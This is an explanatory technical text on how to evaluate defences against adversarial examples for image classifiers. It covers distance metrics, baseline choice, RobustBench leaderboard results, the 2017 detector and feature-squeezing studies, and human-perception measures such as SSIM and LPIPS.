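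If some attacks fail, the evaluator can count those distances as infinite. The median still works as long as fewer than half of the attacks fail, and in the example it stays at 0.2. The mean needs a stated cap. With a cap of 1.0, the undefended mean is still 0.2 and the defended mean is 0.34, whether the attack succeeds or fails on the last image. This protects the result when an attack fails on an image that really is hard to attack. If a faulty attack fails on an easy image, the evaluator will still credit the defence with distance it doesn't provide.

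Images that the network gets wrong before any attack cause a similar problem. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether to count them. Suppose a worthless defence makes the undefended network from the example misclassify the first two images and changes nothing else. Those images should now count as distance 0, so the distances are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, and the mean falls from 0.2 to 0.16. If each network's average covers only the images it classifies correctly, the defended network's mean is 0.27, and the defence seems to have increased the distance by a third, only because the average now leaves out the two images that were easiest to attack.

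Counting misclassified images as zero prevents this. So does averaging over only the images that both networks classify correctly, which here gives 0.27 for each network. The second method hides the lost accuracy, so the evaluator has to report clean accuracy alongside it. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on the use. Carlini and colleagues observe that if attacks are unlikely and an error under attack would do little harm, even a small loss of clean accuracy may be too much.

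A detector can increase the distance an attacker needs by rejecting more images, and one that rejects everything will never accept an adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner therefore ask for the share of ordinary images that a detector rejects. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset the designers had made no claims about, to test detectors trained to recognise adversarial examples. Catching 70% of the adversarial examples meant also rejecting 40% of the ordinary images.

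### Scale and effort

Some programs store brightness from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 255 or from −1 to 1. The same change has an L∞ distance of 0.031 on the first scale, 8 on the second and 0.063 on the third. Many networks also divide their inputs by the typical spread of the pixel values. If that spread is 0.25, distances measured after the division are four times as large. A defence that introduced this step could then appear to quadruple the distance an attacker needs without making the network any harder to attack.

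L2 distance also depends on the size of the image. Changing every value by 0.007 gives an L2 distance of 3.6 on the earlier image, which has 268,203 values, but only about 0.39 on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072. An L2 distance of 1 can therefore be a much larger change to a small image than to a large one.

Unequal effort is harder to spot, because the attacks may have the same name in both columns of a table. In the instructions for the RobustBench software, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues attack a defended CIFAR-10 network on 50 images with a budget of 8/255. A standard run of projected gradient descent leaves 58% of the images correctly classified. Two stronger attacks, run one after the other on the same images, leave 52%. The difference is only three images, but the network didn't change between the runs. If someone had used the weaker attack on a new defence and the stronger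 pair on an old one, the new defence would have gained six percentage points from the weaker attack alone.

Averaging each attack separately can also overstate the distance an attacker needs. Suppose attack X finds distances of 0.2 and 0.6 on two images, and attack Y finds 0.5 and 0.3. Each averages 0.4, but an attacker can run both and keep the smaller distance for each image, which averages 0.25. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting this image-by-image minimum, partly because it stops authors from claiming that defence A is better against attack X while defence B is better against attack Y. They also recommend comparing new defences with the current results for old ones. If a paper claimed 99% accuracy under attack and someone later reduced it to 80%, the comparison should use 80%.

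### Choosing the undefended network

A comparison that meets all these conditions can still mislead if the undefended network was a poor choice. The clearest case is in Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study of detectors, which also covers a defence Bhagoji and colleagues proposed earlier that year.

The defence uses principal component analysis, a standard technique that describes each image as a sum of fixed patterns, ordered by how much they contribute to the variation among the training images. A digit with 784 pixels needs 784 patterns for an exact description, but the first few dozen capture most of the variation between digits. Bhagoji and colleagues kept only the first K patterns and trained a classifier on those K numbers. An attacker can still change the image along the discarded patterns, but those changes don't affect the classifier. If adversarial examples depended on the later patterns,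 as one hypothesis held, attackers would need much larger changes to fool this classifier.

Carlini and Wagner trained 26 such classifiers, with K ranging from 9 to 784, and ran targeted attacks on each. The hardest to attack kept 25 patterns, and attacks on it needed nearly three times the mean distance of attacks on the classifier that kept all 784. The 784-pattern classifier discards nothing, so it is a natural choice for the undefended baseline.

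However, all 26 classifiers were fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. The defence couldn't use convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, because they detect the same small features across the whole picture. That depends on which pixels are next to each other, and a list of K pattern strengths loses this information. When Carlini and Wagner attacked ordinary convolutional networks with no defence, they needed a larger mean distance for almost every one than for the best of the 26. An undefended convolutional network was also more accurate on clean digits, at 99.5%, while the defended classifiers with more than 25 patterns reached 97% or higher.

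Carlini and Wagner also tested whether the weakness came entirely from the architecture, in which case the defence could still be useful on a better network. They used a variant that Bhagoji and colleagues had described but not adopted, which reduces the image to K patterns and then rebuilds a full image from them that a convolutional network can read. When the defended and undefended networks had the same architecture, the defended one was no more robust.

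The nearly threefold increase was real, but it shows only how dropping patterns affects one kind of fully connected network. To decide whether anyone should use the defence, the evaluator also has to compare it with the best ordinary network available for the task. A paper that compares a defence only with an unusually fragile network can make the defence look good.

Carlini and colleagues describe a related check for defences with several parts. Designers often add parts for reasons other than security, such as recovering lost accuracy. The evaluator can remove the parts meant to provide protection and attack the network that remains. If it still seems robust, the leftover parts are probably interfering with the attack, so the distance measured on the full defence is suspect.

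The choice of undefended network affects the measured loss of clean accuracy from a defence as much as the measured benefit. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the clean accuracy of all 186 defended networks in RobustBench with several undefended references. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget, the 98 defended networks were on average 12.0 percentage points less accurate than the best undefended classifier on record, and 7.6 points less accurate than undefended networks of the same or a similar architecture. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the gaps were 17.9 and 8.5 points. The smaller figures are the better estimate of the accuracy lost to the defences themselves, although for about half of the 186 networks Bunzel could find no published accuracy for the exact architecture and used a close relative.

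### Why leaderboards use a fixed budget

Most published comparisons now report robust accuracy at one agreed budget instead of a mean or median distance, which avoids many of the problems described above. An image counts as correct if the attack fails on it and as an error if it is misclassified, so an outlier at distance 2.3 counts no more than an image at 0.3. Evaluators also don't need an undefended network, because they can compare defences directly with one another.

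A fixed budget also suits the way people build defences. Adversarial training usually prepares a network for attacks up to a chosen budget, so the fairest test uses the same one. Croce and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for testing networks under threat models they hadn't been trained for and for averaging results over attacks instead of counting the worst.

Croce and colleagues created RobustBench mainly because nobody could tell which defences worked. There were more than 3,000 papers, and in many of them researchers had tested their own defences with attacks they chose themselves. RobustBench independently tests every submission with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. The attacks can change a CIFAR-10 image by at most 8/255 in L∞ distance or 0.5 in L2 distance, and an ImageNet image by at most 4/255 in L∞ distance. Croce and colleagues took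 these limits from earlier work, where researchers had chosen them so that a change within the limit should not alter the image's true label.

Because RobustBench uses a standardised attack, it restricts which defences it evaluates. It generally doesn't accept networks whose gradients are zero, networks that make random choices while classifying, or networks that solve an optimisation problem for each image. Croce and colleagues argue that such features often make attacks harder to run without making the network much more robust, and that each case needs its own attack. They acknowledge that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard and say they will lift them if reliable standard tests become available.

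The main loss is everything the curve shows at other budgets. For the five images above, the benefit of the defence depends entirely on the budget:

| Budget | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| 0.25 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| 0.35 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1/5 |

A leaderboard that had settled on 0.15 or 0.35 would have found the defence useless.

Testing at a fixed budget can hide partial progress, just as judging whether the change is visible can. A defence that raises the distance an attacker needs from 0.5/255 to 2/255 on every image still scores zero at a budget of 8/255, the same as no defence. In late 2020 the RobustBench website, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, listed one published defence at 0.00%, level with the undefended network, and three more at 1.35% or less. Those defences might have increased the attacker's distance slightly or not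 at all, and we can't tell which from the scores.

High scores also leave the median distance uncertain. If 70% of images survive 8/255, the median measured distance must be above 8/255, but it could be 9/255 or 20/255. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, which covers 16 defences on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, avoids this problem by plotting accuracy over a range of budgets. The curves may cross, in which case no single defence is best at every budget.

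### RobustBench's best results in 2026

In the model tables that accompany the RobustBench software, as of May 2026, the undefended CIFAR-10 network classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly and none under attack at 8/255. The best defended network, which Bartoldson and colleagues presented in 2024, reaches 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under attack. On the late-2020 leaderboard, the top network reached 65.87% under attack, and Mądry and colleagues' pioneering network reached 44.04%. At the L2 budget of 0.5, the best result under attack in the May 2026 tables is 84.97%.

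Bunzel's *VanillaBench* gives a different winner and a higher score for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after training, comes first with 75.28%. The sources differ because Bunzel uses the leaderboard's column for accuracy under AutoAttack alone, while Croce and colleagues use the column for the lowest accuracy from any known evaluation, where MeanSparse comes second with 73.10%. Presumably another attack succeeded on some images where AutoAttack had failed. The correction of about two points is more than three times the gap between first and second place, so the choice of attack changes which defence ranks first. The ranking also changes at the L2 budget, where MeanSparse has 87.28% under AutoAttack alone but ranks below the 84.97% network in the software tables.

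Networks for the harder datasets are further behind. The best network for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, reaches 44.78% at 8/255, and the best for ImageNet reaches 62.12% at half that budget. These figures come from AutoAttack alone, so they may also be a little high.

Bunzel notes that the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, which could mean that progress has slowed or that people have stopped submitting. At least one group has since claimed a higher figure: Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a network built from simulated oscillators and trained without adversarial examples. The network starts each classification from a random state, so it falls outside RobustBench's rules, and they tested it with a version of AutoAttack made for randomised defences. They present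 the leaderboard's figures only as context and say the protocols don't match, so 76.63% can't count as a new record over 73.71%.

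## When the two tests give different verdicts

Two studies from 2017 measured how far an attacker had to move an image with and without a defence, and also commented on how the resulting images looked. Carlini and Wagner studied ten detectors. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. Nicholas Carlini worked on both studies. The results are too old to describe current defences, but distance and appearance can disagree in the same way in any evaluation.

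### Distances before and after

Three of the detectors Carlini and Wagner tested use a neural network to recognise adversarial examples: the eleven-label detector, a separate network that examines the image, and another that examines the values inside the classifier. Kernel density estimation instead compares the values in the classifier's last hidden layer with those for training images that have the label the classifier has just chosen, and rejects the image if its values don't resemble theirs. The dropout detector runs the classifier on the image 30 times, switching off a different random selection of units each time, and rejects the image if the answers vary too much.

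He et al. began with feature squeezing, which simplifies an image before the network classifies it. One version reduces the colour depth, the number of brightness levels a pixel can have. Another smooths the image by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. The combined version runs the classifier on the original image and both simplified copies, and rejects the image if the three sets of probabilities differ too much.

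He and colleagues also attacked a group of 21 digit-recognition networks, one trained on all ten digits and 20 "specialists" each trained on some of them. The designers expected the group to have low confidence on adversarial images. Finally, He and colleagues combined three detectors from the other study (the separate network, the one that examines the classifier's inner values, and kernel density estimation) and rejected any image that at least one of them flagged.

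Both studies adapted the Carlini-Wagner attack to each defence and reported mean L2 distances. The first six rows below come from Carlini and Wagner, and the rest come from He and colleagues.

| Defence | Images | Before | After | Ratio | Authors' visual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleventh label | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 1.1 | none given |
| Separate network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 1.1 | none given |
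| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 1.9 | people begin to notice |
| Dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 1.8 | nearly perceptible |
| Inner-layer network | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 1.3 | indistinguishable |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 1.1 | about 5 | imperceptible |
| Colour depth, 1 bit | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 2.8 | "very small" |
| Combined squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 | 3.4 | "very small" |
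| Specialists | MNIST | 3.65 | 3.87 | 1.1 | small |
| Colour depth, 3 bits | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 4.4 | imperceptible |
| Smoothing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.205 | 1.0 | none given |
| Combined squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.601 | 2.8 | none given |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 1.6 | imperceptible |

The starting distances differ between the studies partly because the attackers had different goals. Carlini and Wagner always aimed for a chosen wrong label, while He and colleagues accepted any wrong label in their attacks on feature squeezing.

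Carlini and Wagner's figure of "about 5" for dropout on CIFAR-10 doesn't match the distances they report. A fivefold increase to 1.1 would need a starting distance of 0.22, but they give 0.169 for another detector on CIFAR-10, which would make the ratio 6.5. Their draft of May 2017 lists an increase of only 95% for dropout. The published paper also gives 3.68 as the largest distance any of the defences required, although it reports 3.81 for kernel density estimation. It is safest to treat the fivefold increase as a rough figure.

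### A fivefold increase that nobody can see

In the table, the two tests conflict most sharply for dropout on CIFAR-10. Dropout increases the attacker's distance roughly fivefold, far more than any other detector in Carlini and Wagner's study. But a distance of 1.1 spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image is only about 0.02 per value, or five steps on the 255-step scale. Carlini and Wagner describe the result as "entirely imperceptible".

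Carlini and Wagner also call dropout the only defence in the study that they hadn't completely broken, and randomisation the most promising direction for future work. Randomisation makes the attack harder because the attacker doesn't know which units the detector will switch off. Carlini and Wagner therefore sampled many versions of the network with different units switched off, and looked for one change that would fool all of them. This is almost as hard as fooling a network whose parameters the attacker can't see, which on CIFAR-10 normally takes a change about four times as large as fooling a known network.

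An attacker with full knowledge of the dropout detector had little advantage over one without that knowledge. On digits, the white-box attack fooled a second network, trained on different data, 90% of the time. Raising this rate to 98% took a mean distance of 4.23, only 15% more than the white-box attack needed. Carlini and Wagner count this as a success for the defence because it removed most of the benefit of knowing the network.

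Both judgements can be right. Randomisation raised the distance a lot, while most of the other detectors barely changed it, so a researcher looking for an idea to develop has good reason to study it further. But the attack still worked on 98% of images, and the changes were invisible, so someone protecting a photo service from hidden manipulation has good reason not to rely on the defence yet.

### Relative and absolute gains

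The dropout detector raised the distance an attacker needed by 1.63 on digits and by about 0.93 on CIFAR-10. The absolute increase was larger on digits, but the relative increase was much larger on CIFAR-10, because the attacker had needed a distance of only 0.169 there without the detector, compared with 2.05 on digits.

A ratio doesn't depend on the brightness scale, as long as both distances use the same one, and it makes defences easier to compare across networks that are not equally fragile. But people see the altered image, not the ratio, so any claim about visibility needs the absolute distance. The three detectors together raised the distance by about 60%, but if the change is spread evenly, this is only an increase from about half a brightness step per value to about 0.8 of a step.

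Suppose, as a simplification, that people start to notice changes at some distance V. A defence then turns an invisible attack into a visible one only if

$$d_{\text{before}} < V \le d_{\text{after}}$$

The defence must therefore multiply the starting distance by at least V divided by that distance. If V is 3.81 for digits, in line with Carlini and Wagner's impression, the starting distance is 2.05 and the factor is about 1.9. For CIFAR-10, they judged that people couldn't see a change of 1.1, so V must be higher. The starting distance there is 0.169, so the factor would have to be more than 6.5.

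Kernel density estimation made changes to digits noticeable by increasing the attacker's distance by 86%, while dropout increased it by several hundred per cent on CIFAR-10 and the changes still weren't noticeable. This is because, even without a defence, the changes to digits were already closer to the threshold at which they become noticeable. Real images don't share a single threshold, since two changes of equal L2 distance can look quite different, but this explanation doesn't depend on their sharing one.

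Absolute distances from different studies can also put defences in the wrong order. Carlini and Wagner needed a distance of 0.227 to beat the inner-layer detector alone, while He and colleagues needed only 0.18 to beat it together with two others. With the same classifier, detectors and attack goal, beating all three should take at least as large a distance, because an image that gets past all three has also got past the inner-layer one. But the experiments weren't equivalent, since the distances without a defence were 0.169 for Carlini and Wagner and 0.11 for He and colleagues. Dividing the defended distance by the undefended one gives 1.3 for one detector and 1.6 for three, which is the expected order.

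Ratios can also mislead, because a poorly chosen starting distance can inflate them. An earlier draft of *Adversarial Example Defenses* reports that the specialists raised the attacker's distance by 81.2%, to 2.50. That implies a starting distance of 1.38, the same as in the feature-squeezing experiments on digits, where any wrong label counted as success. Against the specialists, however, the attackers aimed for a randomly chosen digit, which is harder. The draft seems to have compared a targeted attack with an untargeted one.

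The published version makes a fairer comparison. He and colleagues used targeted attacks on both the group and a single ordinary network, and required each attack to reach at least the confidence that the system under attack normally has on unaltered images. The distance was 3.65 for the single network and 3.87 for the group, a gain of 6% rather than 81%. Even 6% may not mean much, because when they varied the colour depth between 3 and 8 bits, the average distance on digits moved between 1.33 and 1.44, a spread of about 8%, with no clear trend.

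### Noticeable at 3.81, "very small" at 3.86

Carlini and Wagner wrote that at a distance of 3.81, people can begin to notice that a digit has been tampered with. But He et al. called distances of 3.86 and 4.76 "very small".

Both studies measured L2 distance on 784-pixel digits with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, so their distances are in the same units. Spread evenly across the pixels, 3.81 and 3.86 each amount to a change of about 35 steps per pixel on a 0 to 255 brightness scale. The images could still differ, because the attacks worked against different defences and might have changed different parts of the image. The wording also differs, and "very small" may describe the distance more than the picture. But neither study reports that anyone other than its authors judged the images.

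Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) disagreed more strongly in *Feature Squeezing*. They ran He and colleagues' attack on a later version of their own detector. The successful images had mean distances from the originals of 2.80 for an untargeted attack and 4.14 and 4.67 for two targeted ones. They complained that an attacker with no limit on the changes often succeeds only by making images that are "unrecognizable or obviously suspicious to humans". Their untargeted images were closer to the originals, on average, than the images whose changes He and colleagues had called very small.

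Each team's verdict suited its argument. He and colleagues wanted to show that the defence fails, so it helped their case if the changes looked small. Xu and colleagues were defending their own method and benefited if the changes looked large. Neither team need have acted in bad faith, since "small" and "suspicious" can both be fair descriptions of a digit that is still easy to read but has grey smudges around it.

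The choice of examples may also help explain why the verdicts differ. For colour-depth reduction on digits, He and colleagues printed six altered images, at distances of 1.49, 2.61, 2.63, 3.83, 3.89 and 3.90. Three are well below the average of 3.86 and three are close to it. Their CIFAR-10 examples for the same defence follow the same pattern, with the largest at 0.948 and the average at 0.945. Readers therefore saw no images that needed a much larger change than average, if there were any.

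Xu and colleagues tried to settle the matter by limiting the change to any one pixel to 0.3, which many papers treat as reasonable for digits. The untargeted attack's success rate fell from 68% to 1%, and the targeted attack's fell to 0%. The limit replaces a vague judgement with a number that others can check. But the attack was built to keep the L2 distance small, and it typically changed at least one pixel by 0.8 or 0.9. An attack designed for the 0.3 limit might have done much better.

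*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) later reported that stronger versions of existing attacks could bypass the combined detector with "minimal visual distortion". One change was to allow a larger L∞ distance. A critic could therefore object that the attack succeeded only by breaking the distance limit, which makes the visual verdict crucial. The paper argues that defenders should test against the largest changes that still leave an image visually adversarial, so someone must again decide when an image stops qualifying.

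### A combination that was easier to beat than one of its parts

The table's result for feature squeezing on CIFAR-10 is stranger. To fool the classifier after colour-depth reduction alone, He and colleagues needed an average distance of 0.945. They needed only 0.601 to beat the full detector, which adds smoothing and compares the results.

The extra checks probably only appear to weaken the defence because the attack on colour-depth reduction hadn't found the nearest adversarial examples. If every image that beats the full detector also fools the classifier after colour-depth reduction, then the images at an average distance of 0.601 are valid attacks on colour-depth reduction too. In that case, the true average for that defence can't be above 0.601, and the reported 0.945 is too high by at least 57%.

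The full detector adds up the differences between the network's probabilities for the original and simplified versions of an image, and accepts the image if the total is below 0.3076. It doesn't directly check whether the simplified version gets the right label, so an altered image can pass the detector even when colour-depth reduction corrects the label. Suppose the network gives an altered image 60% for the wrong label and 40% for the right one, and gives the reduced version 48% and 52%. The differences add up to 0.24, so the detector accepts the image, even though the classifier gets the reduced version right.

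Such cases can arise only when the network is nearly undecided, because a total difference below 0.3076 can't reverse the order if the wrong label leads the right one by more than 31 percentage points on the unreduced image. He and colleagues also say they aimed to make images that the network classifies the same way with and without squeezing. If they succeeded on every image, the exception doesn't arise. The inference also assumes that both attacks used the same network and sample of images, which seems likely from their description of the set-up, though they don't state it for each experiment.

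The attack on colour-depth reduction was probably weak. Reducing the colour depth rounds every value, so a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the network's output, and the gradient is zero. He and colleagues therefore ran the search on a network without the rounding. After each step, they checked whether the rounded image fooled the network as well, and kept the closest success from several random starts. The draft of *Adversarial Example Defenses* concedes that there is "no guarantee" that this works in general. In the attack on the full detector, the search also followed the gradient from the smoothed copy. That may have led it to changes that survived rounding more easily, but nobody tested this explanation.

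The draft describes another attack on colour-depth reduction, one that searches only among images that already have the reduced number of brightness levels. On CIFAR-10 it found adversarial examples at an average distance of 2.32. Most of that distance comes from rounding, which alone moves the original images by 2.27.

This one defence therefore has three measured distances, if the images that beat the full detector count. Compared with the undefended 0.214, an evaluator would report an elevenfold increase from 2.32, a 4.4-fold increase from 0.945 or a 2.8-fold increase from 0.601. Even 0.601 is only an upper bound on the distance after the defence. On digits, the measured distance was larger for the full detector than for colour-depth reduction alone, 4.76 against 3.86. This is the expected order, but it doesn't show that either attack found the minimum.

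He et al. already considered the changes to CIFAR-10 images imperceptible at a distance of 0.945, so finding closer images only strengthens the visual verdict.

### What each pair of results supports

An attacker's changes can be visible or invisible, and the distance can go up or stay about the same, so an evaluator can get four combinations of results.

If the distance goes up but the changes remain invisible, as with dropout on CIFAR-10, the defence has made the attacker's task harder without preventing hidden attacks. The failure to prevent hidden attacks is more certain than the increase in distance, because a better attack may shrink or remove the increase but can't undo an altered image that already fools the defended network and looks untouched. A paper can fairly present such a defence as a step forward, provided it doesn't claim that users are now safe.

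When a defence increases the distance an attack needs and makes the changes visible, both tests favour it. Kernel density estimation on digits is the best example in the two studies. Together, the results support the claim that, against the attacks tried so far, people might notice changes they would otherwise have missed. This is also the easiest good result to overturn, since a stronger attack could find a smaller, invisible change and reverse both findings. The result also matters little if the attacker has no reason to hide the changes.

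A defence fails both tests when the attacker's changes stay invisible and the distance is no larger than it was without the defence. Smoothing failed both on CIFAR-10, with a distance of 0.205 against 0.214 for the undefended network. Kernel density estimation also failed both on CIFAR-10, although it had nearly doubled the distance on digits. Carlini and Wagner found that 80% of the adversarial photographs already scored as more typical of their new label than the originals did of theirs, so the attacker had no extra work to do. Some defences help the attacker. With a large smoothing filter in place, He and colleagues fooled a digit network at a distance of only 0.612, less than half the 1.38 they needed without it.

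In the remaining case, the changes are visible but the defence doesn't increase the distance an attacker needs. The specialists come close to this. The adversarial digits that fool them are at a distance of 3.87, in the range where Carlini and Wagner thought people would start to notice the changes, but fooling a single ordinary network with similar confidence took a distance of 3.65. Nearly all of the visible change comes from the task and the demand for high confidence, so the defence deserves little credit for it.

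## Does a small distance mean no visible change?

If people noticed every change above a certain distance and none below it, an evaluator could find that distance once and then use distance alone for both tests, without asking viewers again.

A calculation with a CIFAR-10 image shows why this is too much to hope for. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of

$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 1.74$$

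Turning one black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each, so the L2 distance is √3, or about 1.73. The result is a white dot on a dark area, which is easy to see once the image is enlarged. A small change spread over the whole picture looks like a slight tint or a fine grain.

The other two distances rank these changes in opposite orders. The dot is the larger change by L∞ distance, at 1 against 0.031, but the smaller one by L0 distance counted in pixels, at 1 against 1,024.

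In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) split the assumption into two claims and argue that both are false. The first is that every change people miss has a small distance. The second is that every change with a small distance looks harmless to people.

### Shifts, rotations and new colours

If a 32 by 32 picture shows alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, moving the pattern sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The L2 distance between the two pictures is 55.4, the largest possible for an image of this size, but the result is still a picture of the same stripes.

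Photographs show the same effect in a less extreme form. Sharif and colleagues measured two CIFAR-10 photographs that other researchers had shifted and rotated slightly, causing a network to mistake a dog for a cat and a horse for a truck. In each photograph, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, and the L2 distance was at least 15.83, nine times that of the white dot.

A defence can therefore work well against noise but badly against an attack that moves pixels. In *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) trained one CIFAR-10 network on adversarial noise of up to 8/255 and another on images whose pixels had moved by up to 1.6 pixels. The noise-trained network classified 38% of images correctly under the noise attack but only 14% when the attacker moved pixels. The movement-trained network classified 24% correctly under the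 movement attack and 0.4% under the noise attack.

Comparing such different changes requires asking viewers how visible each one is. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) did this in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, using photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Online participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then the other image for a second, and said whether the images differed. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Some pairs were identical, and participants called 4.1% of those different, which gives a baseline for false alarms.

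The table shows how often people said "different" for five kinds of attack, each at three limits.

| Kind of change | Small limit | Medium limit | Large limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, L∞ of 2, 4 or 8 out of 255 | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| Noise, L2 of 2.4, 4.7 or 9.4 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Changes to the numbers in a JPEG file | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Moving pixels | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |

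An evaluator can use these figures to test a defence against changes that are about equally visible. At the medium limits, a network that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained on L∞ noise classified 55.7% of images correctly under L∞ noise, 3.7% under L2 noise and 4.6% when the attacker moved pixels. People noticed L∞ and L2 noise at almost the same rate. The match is approximate because the viewers judged images made against other networks, but that can hardly explain a gap of 52 percentage points in accuracy.

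An evaluator who measured only L∞ distance would conclude that the training had worked, but it did very little to stop an attacker who will use any change that people won't notice.

### Small distances that change the picture

To test the second claim, Sharif and colleagues looked for images within a small distance of the original that people would label differently. They asked 399 people to label 25 small images each, choosing from ten labels. One group saw unaltered images. A second saw adversarial examples built to fool only a network, and a third saw images at a similar distance from the originals, built to fool people as well. Each person saw only one version of an image, so nobody could recognise an altered image from having seen its original.

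The experiments used Mądry and colleagues' defended networks for digits and CIFAR-10. For the L0 experiment, a member of the team edited digits by hand while checking the network's answer. For the L2 experiment, a program started the attack from an image that SSIM rated as either similar or dissimilar to the original, with both kinds at the same distance from it. For the L∞ experiment, the program raised or lowered the SSIM score after each step of the attack.

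| Distance from the original | Unaltered | Built to fool the network | Built to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4–5% of pixels (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ of 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are the share of answers that matched the original label. Guessing would give 10%, so the 3% in the first row means that people were reading a different digit. Their confidence averaged 4.19 on a five-point scale. An attacker allowed to change 35 pixels of a digit can therefore turn it into a different one.

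The CIFAR-10 results need more care because the distance limits were generous. An L∞ distance of 0.1 is about 25/255, three times the limit that RobustBench uses. An L2 distance of 6 is more than three times the largest L2 distance possible when no pixel value changes by more than 8/255. Sharif and colleagues found no accepted L2 limit in earlier work and chose 6 themselves. They concede that lower limits might make it impossible to fool people. Their experiment shows that a distance that is safe for one change can be unsafe for another, but not that 8/255 is unsafe.

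More recent studies also find large differences in visibility between attacks of the same general kind. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, viewers ranked four attacks that all had an L∞ budget of 16/255, and they picked out the most visible one nearly three times as often as either of the two least visible. A budget is an upper limit, and some attacks may use less of it than others, which is another reason not to infer visibility from the budget.

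*IAP* (2025) describes an attack that changes only a patch of an image, with the patch's position and contents chosen so that people won't notice it. In a test, 28 people with a background in machine learning saw each altered image beside the clean one, and could answer that either one, both or neither was altered. They identified the altered image in 4.2% of pairs, compared with 94.5% for an attack that wasn't designed to go unnoticed. Because they could answer "neither", the 4.2% isn't comparable with the result of a forced choice, where guessing gives 50%.

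### SSIM and LPIPS

Perceptual metrics are an attempt to keep the convenience of a distance while matching human judgement more closely. SSIM, the structural similarity index, dates from 2004 and compares small windows of two images. For windows x and y with average brightness μ, variance σ² and covariance σₓᵧ, the score is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}$$

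The first fraction compares brightness. The second compares contrast and pattern, and is highest when the two windows get lighter and darker in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for brightness between 0 and 1. Identical windows score 1. The image's score is the average over all windows.

Suppose a window has an average brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, like a patch of hazy sky. Adding 0.05 to every value gives an SSIM of 0.995. Adding speckle, which raises half the values by 0.05 and lowers the rest by 0.05 in a pattern unrelated to the picture, gives 0.70. The L2 and L∞ distances are the same in both cases, but the speckle reduces SSIM much more than the brightening does. In a busier window, such as grass with a standard deviation of 0.2, the same speckle gives 0.97. This agrees with experience, since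 noise is harder to see in grass than in sky.

SSIM still compares values at matching positions, so it handles movement badly. The rotated horse that Sharif and colleagues examined scored only 0.36 against its original. They also found that pictures of different things can score high. A portrait of Judi Dench with Daniel Craig's face pasted in scored 0.95 against the original portrait, higher than the 0.87 for the original with random noise added.

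LPIPS, from 2018, uses a neural network that has already learned to classify photographs. Each layer of such a network produces a grid of positions, with a list of numbers at each position that records how strongly various features are present there. To compare two images, a program runs both through the network and compares these lists. In the version that Laidlaw and colleagues used, the distance is

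$$d(x_1,x_2)=\sqrt{\sum_{l}\frac{1}{w_l h_l}\sum_{p}\big\|\hat g_l(x_1)_p-\hat g_l(x_2)_p\big\|_2^2}$$

Here ĝₗ(x)ₚ is the list at position p in layer l, rescaled to length 1, and wₗ and hₗ are the width and height of that layer's grid. Dividing by the number of positions stops the large early layers from dominating. The original LPIPS also multiplies each feature by a weight learned from people's similarity judgements, as *AEROBLADE* (2024) explains. Deeper layers respond to larger areas of the picture, so shifting the picture by one pixel changes their lists much less than it changes the pixel values.

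### Attacks that minimise a perceptual distance

An attacker can minimise a perceptual distance instead of L2 distance. Jordan and colleagues ran a Carlini-Wagner attack on their noise-trained CIFAR-10 network with LPIPS as the distance. One version of the attack could only add noise, and the other could also move pixels. Both fooled the network on every image, but the average LPIPS distance was 32% smaller when the attack could also move pixels. Like measured L2 distance, measured perceptual distance is therefore an upper bound on the smallest distance that fools the network, and it can fall when the attacker has another way to change the image.

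Moving pixels and adding noise are useful in different places. Moving pixels does nothing to a plain sky, because neighbouring pixels have the same value. At the edge between a black object and a white wall, moving pixels by half a pixel can change a value by 0.5, about sixteen times a noise budget of 8/255.

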